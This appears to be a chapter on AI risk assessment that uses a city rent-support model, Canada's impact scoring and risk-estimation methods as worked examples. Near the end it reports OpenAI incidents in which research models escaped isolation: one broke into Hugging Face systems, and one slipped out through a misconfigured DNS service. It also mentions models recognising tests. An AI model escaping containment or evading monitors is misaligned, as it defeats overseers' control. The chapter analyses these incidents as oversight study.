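Organisations tend to leave a system's retirement until last, when the people who built it may have moved on and money may be short. Other software may still depend on the system. Staff may delete records needed for an appeal, or keep personal data longer than necessary.

Character.AI let people chat with invented characters, sometimes about very personal matters. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. It announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Its users' data then became one of the assets it could sell. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

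In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company stated in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. This exception can protect only children whose age the company knows.

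This was a change of owner and the software has not been retired, but the case is still useful because the organisation that made the original promises to users is handing over their data. An assessor who planned only for switching off the servers would have missed this transfer.

Start-ups often fail, and although nobody at the company's launch could have known whether or when it would, there was a recent precedent. The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and later sold its customers' data with the business. Before launch, any company that holds intimate data should write a retirement plan that specifies who would get the data in a bankruptcy and what a buyer may do with them, limits how long the company keeps them, and names somebody to carry out deletions. A bankruptcy court may not follow every part of that plan, so deleting data before any bankruptcy is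 the safest option.

The rent scheme also needs a plan, even though the city is unlikely to sell it. If each flagged file waits 33 days, as Denise's did, about 180 applications are waiting at any time. Switching off the model does not release these applicants' payments, so somebody has to check the files or pay the applicants. The city must also keep its decision records until the appeal period ends.

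### Questions and evidence by stage

| Stage | Scenario question | Evidence that should exist by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Whom would the rule treat wrongly even if the software followed it perfectly? | Legal advice on the rule, worked examples for irregular cases, and answers to objections |
| Data | Who could have a great need that the data fail to show? | A statement of what any proxy measures, compared with the real target for each group |
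| Testing | What if the model does worse here than it did for the developer? | Local results, using the users' definition of success and counting false alarms |
| Deployment | What would a person get through each route to the system? | A list of routes, with the safeguards and test results for each |
| Change | What could get worse without affecting any figure we track? | Old and new versions compared on the same cases, and a tested way to go back |
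| Retirement | Who would be left waiting, and who would hold the data, if this ended tomorrow? | A plan for open cases, records, deletion and any sale, with a named owner |

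## Rating and estimating the risks

The city cannot fix everything on its long list of things that could go wrong with the rent-support scheme before launch, so it has to work out which ones matter most. Touzet and colleagues use a 1981 definition from the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who described a risk by what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The city's workshop and safety engineering dealt with what can happen. Rating or estimating a risk means working out its likelihood and consequences.

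Assessors mostly rate and estimate risks with a matrix, a points questionnaire, a set of verbal levels or a calculation. The same scheme can look quite different depending on which method they use.

### Matrices and multiplied scores

A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. A team puts each risk in a cell and often multiplies its likelihood and severity ratings to get a score. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, in which officials use a matrix to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks. Managers like matrices because they can read one in seconds.

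Suppose a team divides likelihood into five equal bands, from 0–20% up to 80–100%, and does the same with losses on a scale of 0 to 100. It then rates two risks:

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Bands | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21% | 41 | 2 and 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 8.6 |
| B | 19% | 79 | 1 and 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 15.0 |

The team would deal with A first, although B's expected loss (chance multiplied by loss) is about 75% higher. This happens because A is just above the bottom of both its bands, while B is just below the top of both of its own. Bands of equal width also hide important differences between low chances, since a one-in-a-thousand chance and a 19% chance both count as band 1.

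Wider bands at the top help with rare events. If each band covers values ten times as large as the band below, the team should add the two band numbers instead of multiplying them, because the band numbers act as exponents and adding exponents multiplies the quantities. This ranks risks roughly correctly, but two risks in the same cell can still differ almost a hundredfold.

A less obvious problem is that the rating depends on what the likelihood refers to. In the rent scheme, the model wrongly flags 1,520 of the 19,200 applicants whose forms contain no disqualifying error, which is 7.9%, or band 1. Those 1,520 are 76% of the 2,000 flagged applicants, which is band 4. The model is also practically certain to wrongly flag somebody within a year, which is band 5. All three figures are correct, so an official who wants a low rating can get one by choosing the first. A team can also lower a rating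 by splitting the risk. A 30% chance of harm is in band 2, but if the team lists two separate causes with a 15% chance each, both are in band 1.

FMEA's risk priority number has the same weaknesses, but it multiplies three ratings instead of two. A rare catastrophe (severity 10, occurrence 2, detection 3) and a frequent nuisance (severity 2, occurrence 10, detection 3) both score 60. In the city's FMEA table, the out-of-date payroll records had an occurrence rating of 8 and the lost status update had a 2. Multiplying these ratings treats the first problem as four times as common as the second. If old records caused 500 wrong flags a year and lost updates held up five tenants, the first would actually be 100 times as common.

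A matrix can still be useful as a picture of the risks, but the city should write down the estimate behind each rating, including the period and the people it covers, and set its priorities from those estimates.

### Canada's points

In Canada's AIA, each answer carries points and the total decides how much oversight a system needs. The 65 risk questions fall into six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
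|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 |

The 41 mitigation questions, on consultation and safeguards, are worth up to 77 points. Under the Government of Canada's rules, a department deducts 15% from its raw score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, sets the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III and anything higher is Level IV.

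Suppose the rent-support city borrows the questionnaire and gets a raw score of 90. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so everything depends on whether it has 61 mitigation points or 62:

| Mitigation points | Score after any deduction | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 90 | 53% | III |
| 62 | 90 × 0.85 = 76.5 | 45% | II |

One point moves the scheme from "high impact" to "moderate impact", while the first 61 points do not change the score. A department has to involve humans more in decisions when the impact level is higher.

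Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* shows the deduction in practice. It covers a prototype assistant for staff who are clearing a backlog of public servants' pay cases. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* gives the assessment's release date as April 2024. The raw score was 54, the mitigation score 37 and the final score 46, which is 54 × 0.85 rounded up. An older version of the tool had a maximum of 46 mitigation points, which would put the threshold for the deduction at 36.8. If the department used that version, the system qualified by 0.2 points. It would have been at Level II with or without the deduction. A claims system in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* had 29 mitigation points and received no deduction from its raw score of 30.

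The pay assistant earned its deduction even though the department answered "No" when asked whether clients would have a way to challenge a decision. Many of its points came from promises, such as one point for the department saying it would publish its process for testing data for bias. Departments fill in the questionnaire again before launch, when many of the "Will you" questions in the 2025 wording become "Have you", so a promise is no longer enough to earn those points. The department still marks its own answers, though it must be ready to supply evidence on request.

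The rule on unknown answers is harder to defend. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it means that not knowing the answer lowers the score. In the pay assistant's assessment, using data from several sources added four points. If the city couldn't answer five risk questions worth four points each, its score could fall from 90 to 70, which is Level II even without any safeguards.

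The 2025 wording offers "Unsure" as an answer to a few questions, including whether the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination, and officials who choose it must explain why. This is better than having them guess, because readers could mistake a guess for a known answer. A cautious team could go further and calculate its score twice, once with the lowest-scoring option for everything it doesn't know and once with the highest. If the two scores give different levels, the team needs more information.

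Adding up points can also dilute a serious harm. Data questions are worth slightly more than impact questions. The pay assistant got 12 points for using several data sources, an internet-connected device and other IT systems, but only six for its effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment combined. A system that got every available point for its impact and its type of decision, and none for anything else, would have 60 points out of 169, or 36%, and count as moderate.

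Officials set the weights by judgement. Kaye (2024) interviewed two members of the team in charge of the AIA for *AI Governance on the Ground* and reports that the team assigns points to each question according to its significance relative to the others. Kaye warns that scores from such tools can create new risks when people misread them. It is easy, for example, to compare raw scores from different years even though the maximum has risen from 126 to 169. A raw score of 40 would have been 32% of the old maximum, which is Level II, but is 24% of the current one, which is Level I.

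In the AIA's favour, its scoring is unusually open. According to the Government of Canada's *aia-eia-js*, the public repository for a prototype of the tool, each scored answer's label ends with its points. Anyone can add up the points in the pay assistant's published answers and get 54 and 37. Readers can rarely check an ordinary risk matrix this way. The AIA works reasonably well for its purpose, which is sorting systems by how much scrutiny they need. But a score of 45% does not mean a 45% chance of anything, and it does not estimate how many people will be harmed.

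### A level for each right

The FRIA advice note by Mantelero, a law professor, rejects this kind of total. As Rijo describes the method, assessors give each affected right its own level (low, medium, high or very high) and never average the levels of different rights. Each level depends on how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect, how serious it is and how hard it would be to undo.

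Suppose the city rates the effect on housing assistance as very high, and the effects on data protection, property and freedom of expression as low. On a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (very high), the average would be 1.75, or roughly medium. If the city then added four more rights that the model barely affects, each rated 1, the average would fall to 1.4, which rounds to low. The city would have lowered its overall rating by assessing more rights, even though the effect on tenants had not changed.

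Separate ratings also stop assessors from focusing on one familiar right and overlooking the rest. Mantelero argues that when assessors use a data protection impact assessment to examine rights, they tend to justify the decision in data protection terms and neglect other rights. The city might have a sound legal basis for using payroll records, secure storage and a short retention period, and Denise could still wait 33 days for her rent money.

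The method is starting to reach ordinary deployers. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, describes a desktop program from the Catalan data protection authority (APDCAT) that rates four risk indicators for each affected right. Mantelero also led the working group behind the Catalan model, according to APDCAT's *Entrevista Alessandro Mantelero FRIA*, so the program is not independent support for the method.

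Two teams using verbal levels can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a harm is "high" or "very high". The levels are also too broad to show gradual improvement. If the city halved the number of households harmed, the level could easily stay the same. The note's ratings work best for preventing anyone from trading off a serious harm against several trivial ones, but the city has to count the households harmed to find out whether things are getting better.

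### Multiplying along the chain

The worst outcome for an eligible tenant is to lose the support altogether. For this to happen, the model has to flag her by mistake, a caseworker has to uphold the flag, and nobody can put the refusal right afterwards. The city knows that there are 1,520 wrong flags a year. Suppose it guesses that caseworkers uphold 20% of them, and that 70% of those refusals are never corrected, because the tenant doesn't appeal or the appeal fails:

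1,520 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 213 households a year

If caseworkers upheld half of the wrong flags, the figure would be 532. The safety analysis illustrated the effect of quotas with a much lower rate, one in twenty, which would give 53.

| Wrong flags upheld | Eligible tenants refused | Corrected later | Never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76 | 23 | 53 |
| 20% | 304 | 91 | 213 |
| 50% | 760 | 228 | 532 |

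A tenfold range is still useful, because the city can use it to decide which estimate to improve first. If the upheld rate stays at 20% and the share never corrected varies from 50% to 90%, the result only moves between 152 and 274. The city should therefore start by measuring how often caseworkers uphold wrong flags. For instance, a second caseworker could recheck a sample of refusals, although a small sample would leave considerable uncertainty.

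The calculation covers only one harm, a year without support. At the 20% rate, caseworkers clear the other 1,216 wrong flags, but those tenants still get their money a month late. Adding them to the 213 would treat the two harms as equal, so the city should report them separately.

Each percentage must also apply to the people left at that step. The 70% has to be the share of wrongly refused tenants whose refusals stand, not a figure for tenants in general, because people who struggle to send proof may well struggle to appeal too.

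Suppose half of the 1,520 are in this position. Caseworkers uphold 35% of their flags, and 85% of the refusals stand. For the other half, the rates are 5% and 55%. The simple averages are still 20% and 70%, but the total is now 247 households instead of 213, and 226 of them are in the first group. An estimate based only on the averages would miss both the extra harm and its concentration in the first group.

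### Asking people who might know

When nobody has measured a rate, an organisation can use *expert elicitation*, a structured way of getting estimates from people with relevant knowledge. The facilitator starts with a precise question: of every 100 eligible tenants whom the model wrongly flags, how many will a caseworker refuse? Each expert answers alone, giving a lowest, highest and best estimate, with reasons. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again in private, so that nobody has to contradict a manager in front of colleagues. The facilitator combines the second set of answers.

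Suppose the best estimates are 5% from the team leader, 10% from a caseworker, 25% from an official who hears appeals and 40% from a tenants' adviser. The average is 20%, the figure in the city's calculation. But the team leader's estimate implies 53 lost households, while the adviser's implies 426. Reporting only the average would hide a serious disagreement.

The experts' reasons may be more useful here than the average of their estimates. The team leader sees daily totals and never learns which refusals were wrong. The adviser mostly meets tenants who have had problems, so 40% may be too high. The appeals official doesn't see anyone who gave up. A good facilitator asks a few questions with known answers, such as how many appeals succeeded last year, to find out whose ranges usually contain the right answer, and gives less weight to experts who are always confident but often wrong.

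Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts. They note that analysts have used expert judgement in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies, but that collecting it takes time and money, and that it is prone to cognitive biases. Experts also find it hard to give informed estimates without data to calibrate against, so their estimates cannot replace the recheck of refusals. The estimates do give the city something to work with until the results arrive, and a record of what each expert expected.

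### Ranges instead of single figures

The city could keep the disagreement in the calculation by running a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer picks a value for each uncertain rate, works out the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose every upheld rate from 5% to 50% is equally likely, and so is every never-corrected rate from 50% to 90%. About one run in ten would then give fewer than 100 lost households, and about one in ten would give more than 500. "Probably between 100 and 500" reflects what the city knows much better than the single figure of 213.

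Even this range assumes that the two rates are unrelated, but a city short of staff might both make hasty refusals and handle appeals badly. If the rates rose and fell together perfectly, the same four-fifths of results would run from about 80 to 595. Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. Checking the assumption gets harder as a model grows, because five uncertain quantities have ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities have 45.

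Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, borrows tools from finance and reliability engineering to model AI risk. A *Markov chain* gives the probability of moving from one state to another, such as from normal operation to a minor failure. A *copula* is a function that links separate probability distributions, so that a bad result in one can make a bad result in another more likely.

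Perrier also proposes *lookalike distributions* for cases with no AI data. The analyst starts with records from a similar process without AI, then adds a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure:

chance of a result = (1 − ε) × chance in normal conditions + ε × chance in an extreme failure

The city could try this with a bad year. Suppose there is a 5% chance that, after some change in management, caseworkers uphold every flag. At the same 70% rate, 1,064 eligible households would lose their support for good, compared with 213 in a normal year. The average over many years is 0.95 × 213 + 0.05 × 1,064, or about 255. An official who saw only that average would prepare for a year slightly worse than normal, not for one five times as bad.

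Perrier therefore recommends measures beyond the average. *Value at risk* is the level that losses will not exceed with a chosen probability. In this example, 95% of years are normal, so value at risk at 90% is 213 households and does not reflect the bad year at all. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst cases. For the worst 5% of years, it is 1,064 households.

The obvious weakness is the choice of ε. Perrier suggests that domain experts estimate ε and then adjust it as data arrive. He demonstrates the method on a simulated delivery business in which robots take over picking goods in a warehouse. The simulation shows how to do the calculation, but not that records from older machines can predict how AI will fail.

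### Risk models for frontier AI

Recent attempts to estimate the risks of *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, use the same arithmetic. Developers usually test what a model can do, for example whether it can find a weakness in software. Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability is a source of risk but does not measure how large the risk is. To estimate harm, an assessor also has to consider who would use the capability, against which targets and with what result.

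Jackson and colleagues describe a six-step method that Malcolm Murray and others published in 2025. Analysts choose representative scenarios and break each into the number of attempts, the chance of completing every step and the size of the harm. They first use historical data to estimate these figures for the case where no AI is involved, then ask experts how much an AI system with a given score on a capability test would change each one. A Monte Carlo simulation turns the answers into a range for yearly damage.

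Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year. Each attack has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 20%, so 4% of attacks succeed. If each successful attack does €1 million in damage, the 20 successes a year do €20 million. If AI raises the last success rate from 20% to 30%, the damage rises to €30 million. If AI also lets each group attempt twice as many attacks, the damage rises to €60 million. In this example, the extra attempts add more damage than the extra skill, and a test of the model's hacking ability would not have shown that.

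A companion study applied the method to cyber attacks, using two hacking benchmarks to test the models' capabilities. It found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack, in some because the models made new things possible, and in others mainly because they increased the number of attacks or let less skilled people take part.

Jackson and colleagues compare this with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a probability that depends on the items leading into it. The network handles related causes directly and lets analysts update the result when new evidence arrives. But an item with five yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 32 combinations, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it awkward to model attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

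European rules already depend on companies being able to estimate AI risks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers providers of the most advanced models, which the AI Act describes as posing "systemic risk". According to Jackson and colleagues, signatories must carry out systemic risk modelling (Measure 3.3), which means working out how a model could lead to a large-scale harm, and systemic risk estimation, which means judging how likely and how severe that harm is. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are.

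Because the code does not fix one method in detail, two companies could model the same attack with different diagrams and assumptions. A regulator could not easily tell whether the lower estimate came from a safer model or a more lenient method. But if the code had fixed a method, companies might now be stuck with an immature one. A better interim rule would require each company to publish its scenarios, inputs and ranges, so that others could at least redo the calculations.

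### The charge of false precision

Critics of quantified risk models can point out that the figures look more certain than they are. The city's figure of 213 households, for example, is given to three digits, but one of its inputs is a guess and another is the average of estimates from four people who disagree. Once the figure appears in a report, readers will probably remember it and forget the guesswork.

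Risks are harder to estimate for frontier AI. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that developers can game benchmarks, that models may recognise when they are being tested, and that incident reports miss many failures. It will also become harder to estimate how much harm AI adds, because few attackers will still work without it. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. It could list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose model.

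Defenders of quantification reply that a team that rates a risk "medium" has also made an estimate, without stating it. Jackson and colleagues argue that numbers let people compare different risks, check how much a safeguard helps and set measurable limits. They also say that building a model is useful even before anyone fills in the figures, because it exposes assumptions and missing evidence. Some of these researchers develop such models themselves, so they are not neutral. But the rent scheme supports their last point, because the city learned which rate to measure from its calculation even though it couldn't trust the result.

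False precision is also at least as bad in the alternatives. An FMEA score of 336 has three digits too, but no unit. A reader who doubts the 213 can replace the 20% with another rate and see how the result changes, which isn't possible with a rating of "high" or an occurrence rating of 8.

The case for using numbers is therefore strong where the chain of events is short and the events can be counted, as in the rent scheme, but weaker for rare catastrophes. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could compare developers' estimates with limits that society has set in advance. They also found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine such estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events, which developers cannot yet give for today's AI models. An estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten may still show which step in an attack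 deserves the most attention, but it is a poor basis for declaring that a model is just inside the limit.

For the rent scheme, the city could record the risk like this: "Each year, probably between 100 and 500 eligible households lose their support and never get it back. The figure depends mainly on how often caseworkers uphold wrong flags, which nobody has measured." It could add the rights-based method's risk level for housing assistance, which should be very high whether the number is closer to 100 or 500.

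## Choosing safeguards, monitoring them and deciding whether to proceed

The city expects its rent model to delay money for 1,520 eligible households a year and to cause between 100 and 500 of them to lose their support permanently. Officials now have to decide what to change, how much of the remaining risk to accept, and whether to launch. They will be tempted to start with whatever is easiest to arrange, such as a training day for caseworkers, which needs a room and a trainer, rather than a new payment rule, which the finance department has to agree to.

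### Safeguards in order of strength

Safety specialists rank safeguards higher the less they depend on somebody doing the right thing every time. The family's hot-water tank is as good an example of this ranking as any software.

| Safeguard | Hot-water tank | Rent scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Store the water at a lower temperature | Pay applicants during the check |
| Change the design | Fit a mixing valve | Have the model ignore old payroll records, or flag fewer applications |
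| Add checks | Test the bath with a thermometer | Have a second caseworker reread every refusal |
| Train and warn | Put a sticker on the tap | Retrain caseworkers |
| Compensate | Pay for treating the burn | Refund late charges and loan interest |

Compensation comes last because it starts after the harm and usually reaches only the people who ask for it. The order is only a default, because a strong safeguard can still be the wrong choice if it creates a new hazard, as the lukewarm tank does by letting Legionella grow.

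The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which contains guidance and a risk workbook for public bodies, instead sorts responses by whether a department avoids a risk, limits it, transfers it to somebody else or accepts it. These categories describe the department's own exposure, so they can hide a weak safeguard. Under "transference", the toolkit suggests making users aware that they rely on a system's output at their own risk and must verify it. In the city, that would shift the blame to a caseworker with a daily quota without helping Denise.

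### Three options for the rent scheme

Suppose rent support is worth €200 a month. In the middle estimates from the risk calculation, caseworkers uphold 20% of wrong flags, and 70% of the resulting refusals are never corrected. The city uses these figures to compare three changes.

Paying applicants during the check means that no eligible household waits for its money. The 480 applicants who don't qualify each receive about one payment before a caseworker reaches their file, at a total cost of €96,000 a year.

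The software company raises the score at which the model flags an application, so it flags 1,000 a year instead of 2,000. Suppose 320 of those contain a disqualifying error and 680 do not. Fewer households wait, but the model now misses 480 errors.

**Retraining caseworkers.** Suppose training halves the share of wrong flags that they uphold, from 20% to 10%. All 1,520 households still wait.

| Option | Eligible households held up | Eligible households that lose support for good | Errors found | Paid to ineligible households |
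|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,520 | 213 | 480 | €768,000 |
| Pay during the check | 0 | 213 | 480 | €864,000 |
| Flag 1,000 | 680 | 95 | 320 | €1,152,000 |
| Retrain caseworkers | 1,520 | 106 | 480 | €768,000 |

Paying applicants during the check is the cheapest way to end the delays. It costs a quarter as much as flagging fewer cases, because an applicant being checked receives one month's payment, while an ineligible applicant the city misses receives a year's. However, it does not prevent wrong refusals, and if the city reclaims the first payment from everyone it refuses, 304 eligible households will lose their support and also owe €200 each. The city should therefore not reclaim any payment until the appeal deadline has passed.

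Retraining looks good in the table only because of the assumed 10%. The quota would still reward quick refusals, so the city would have to drop it before retraining could have much effect.

The table also leaves out the support that the 213 households wrongly losing it would have received, about €511,000 a year. This looks like a saving on a budget sheet, so the assessment should state that the city will not count it as a benefit.

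The best package is probably to pay during the check, drop the quota and add a second reader for refusals. On the current estimate, the second reader would have 784 refusals to reread (480 correct and 304 wrong), which would take 196 working days at four files a day. That is most of one person's working year, which is a lot of work for one safeguard unless people do catch a model's mistakes.

### Whether people catch a model's errors

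Nearly every AI assessment lists human oversight as a safeguard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for oversight, argues that its effectiveness depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Denise's caseworker had trouble with all three. Her screen did not show the age of the payroll record, the quota gave her little time to ask, and by the time she cleared the flag the rent was a week late.

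Experiments suggest that people may oversee a system poorly even when they have the information they need. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which seeing a model's score did not make participants' decisions more accurate. In some conditions, it widened the racial disparity in those decisions because participants anchored on the score. The same work cites a 1999 study in which flight crews cross-checked less when they had automation, and followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves. Neither result applies directly to a housing office, but doctors treating real patients also did little to correct the racial bias in the cost-based health score.

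*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies:

- have people judge the case before they see the recommendation;
- show a range instead of a single score;
- require a written reason for agreeing with the model as well as for disagreeing;
- keep workloads low enough for people to think;
- audit a sample of the cases in which they agreed.

The city makes it easier to agree with the model than to disagree, and requiring written reasons for both would help correct that.

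It is harder to have caseworkers judge a file before they know whether the model flagged it, because they receive only flagged files. The city could hide the flag by mixing in 500 unflagged applications a year, which it would pay as normal. Caseworkers could expect to find only about nine errors in these, so this is a poor way to catch mistakes. But it would stop them from treating a file's arrival as evidence against the tenant, and it would give the city its only direct measure of what the model misses. The city also needs to mix some cleared files in with the refusals it sends to the second reader.

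The design of the overseer's job matters as much as the design of the screen. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that organisations usually choose overseers who are either experts in the subject or trained to detect AI failures, and calls the design of their work an overlooked part of oversight. The city's caseworkers know housing rules well, but nobody has taught them which mistakes this model tends to make.

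Somebody must also be answerable for the result. In their work on autonomous weapons, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven asked that a system's behaviour respond to human reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies their test to an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The system did not respond to the constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person had effective responsibility when it turned somebody away.

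Accuracy alone is a bad measure of how well caseworkers review flags. Since 76% of the city's flags are wrong, a caseworker who clears every flag without reading the file will be right 76% of the time but will uphold none of the correct flags. The city needs to measure both the share of wrong flags that caseworkers clear and the share of correct flags that they uphold.

It can measure both by planting files with known answers in the ordinary queue. Caseworkers shouldn't know which files these are, or they will take more care than usual. Fifty planted files from eligible tenants would give only a rough estimate. If caseworkers refuse ten of them, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. With 400 files and 80 refusals, the range narrows to about 16% to 24%.

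### Fixing the acceptance criteria first

An *acceptance criterion* is a result that the system must achieve before the organisation will use it. The organisation should set it before anybody has seen the results. Otherwise, if a team learns three weeks before launch that its caseworkers are wrongly refusing 8% of eligible tenants, it will be tempted to justify a limit of 10%.

The city writes three:

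- The city never withholds a payment because of a flag that nobody has checked.
- The two readers together wrongly refuse fewer than 5% of the eligible tenants whom the model flags.
- No large group of applicants has a wrong-flag rate more than one and a half times the overall 7.9%.

The second criterion needs a test that the readers could fail. Suppose the city plants 60 files from eligible tenants and the readers refuse none of them. If the true rate of wrong refusals were 5%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%, so the city could be reasonably confident that the rate is lower. With one wrong refusal, the city would need 93 files for the same confidence. Officials must choose the number of files beforehand, because a team that adds files after each error will eventually pass.

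Even at 5%, about 53 eligible households a year would permanently lose their support. Whether that is tolerable is a political judgement that no test can settle, but the criterion at least requires somebody to express that judgement as a number of households.

The UK toolkit deals with this through *risk appetite*, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take. It says departments should set their risk appetite before planning safeguards, ideally with approval from the departmental board. It describes five levels for each type of risk, from "averse" to "eager". The toolkit calls risk appetite the most challenging part of any such framework.

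Its examples show why. An "averse" department has no appetite for a project in which people might contest a decision, and could meet that standard by making complaints difficult. At the "eager" end of the legal scale, a department accepts projects with exceptional benefits even if it will probably lose in court over them, which is an alarming option to give officials after Robodebt. The scoring table is also odd. It rates a delay of more than 24 hours as "catastrophic" and a cost to citizens below £1,000 as "negligible", so Denise's 33-day delay would get the highest score and her €45 late charge the lowest.

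Departments are supposed to replace these examples with their own, but a lazy department will leave them unchanged. The toolkit appeared in September 2026 and reports no results from its use, so for now its value is that it has departments set the limit before they choose safeguards.

### Who signs

The person who wants the system should not be the only one to approve it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the EU's code for general-purpose AI that covers who is responsible for risk. Providers of the most advanced models must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. ASIS International, an association of security professionals,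 lists who these people are, including the supervisory board, executives, operational teams, and internal and external auditors.

The code's division of roles works well for a city, although the code does not apply to one. The head of the scheme owns the risk because she can change the quota and the payment rule. A risk officer outside her department helps with the method and monitors the figures. The council's housing committee oversees the head of the scheme and signs off on the remaining risk. Internal auditors check that the safeguards exist. If the head of the scheme also chose the auditors' sample, the arrangement would be much less effective, even though it would look the same on paper.

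The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives each organisation in the supply chain the tasks it has the information and ability to carry out. Under that rule, the software company fixes the use of old payroll records and the city fixes the letters.

The Commission's report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with recommendations and a checklist. It is a work of legal interpretation, so it offers no evidence that AI companies organised this way have fewer incidents.

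### When the answer should be no

An unlawful rule should stop a project whatever its score, and so should a serious and irreversible harm for which nobody can name a working safeguard. The city should also reject a project if a cheaper option does nearly as well, for example if adding a question about second jobs to the form would prevent most of the 480 errors that the model would find.

Delaying a launch is reasonable when the decision depends on something nobody has measured. If the planted files are not ready by the launch date, the city can run the model silently, pay everyone and compare its flags with what caseworkers find in random checks. Officials find it easier to say no to a launch when they have a fallback.

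Companies sometimes wait before proceeding. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. The company had strong reason to pause because, during a cybersecurity test in July, one of its research models had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

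### OpenAI's stage reviews

OpenAI set out its revised arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes them in detail. A model passes through research, use by staff and external release. Before each move, OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or hold back the release.

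| Stage | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Research | Isolation from the internet, and monitoring |
| Internal use | The model's trained behaviour, automatic filters, and monitoring |
| External release | The model's trained behaviour, automatic filters, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI changes its safeguards because the model's exposure changes. During training, OpenAI does not yet trust the model to behave well, so it relies on containment. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so containment can no longer be the main safeguard.

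Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Executives who want to release a model can therefore overrule the advisers, but the board committee can find out. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework.

The best evidence on how well safeguards work comes from an incident on 20 September, after the July breach had already led to tighter controls. A model in training got past its isolation by exploiting a badly configured DNS service, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring worked, detecting this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. But the response was slow, and the job stopped only after two and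 a half hours.

OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. A central control can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Somebody has to give that order, so the more important change may be that a job now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

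The new monitoring has an overhead of about 20% of computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has also not finished developing its safeguards. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats a full *safety case*, a complete evidence-based argument about the risk, as an aspiration.

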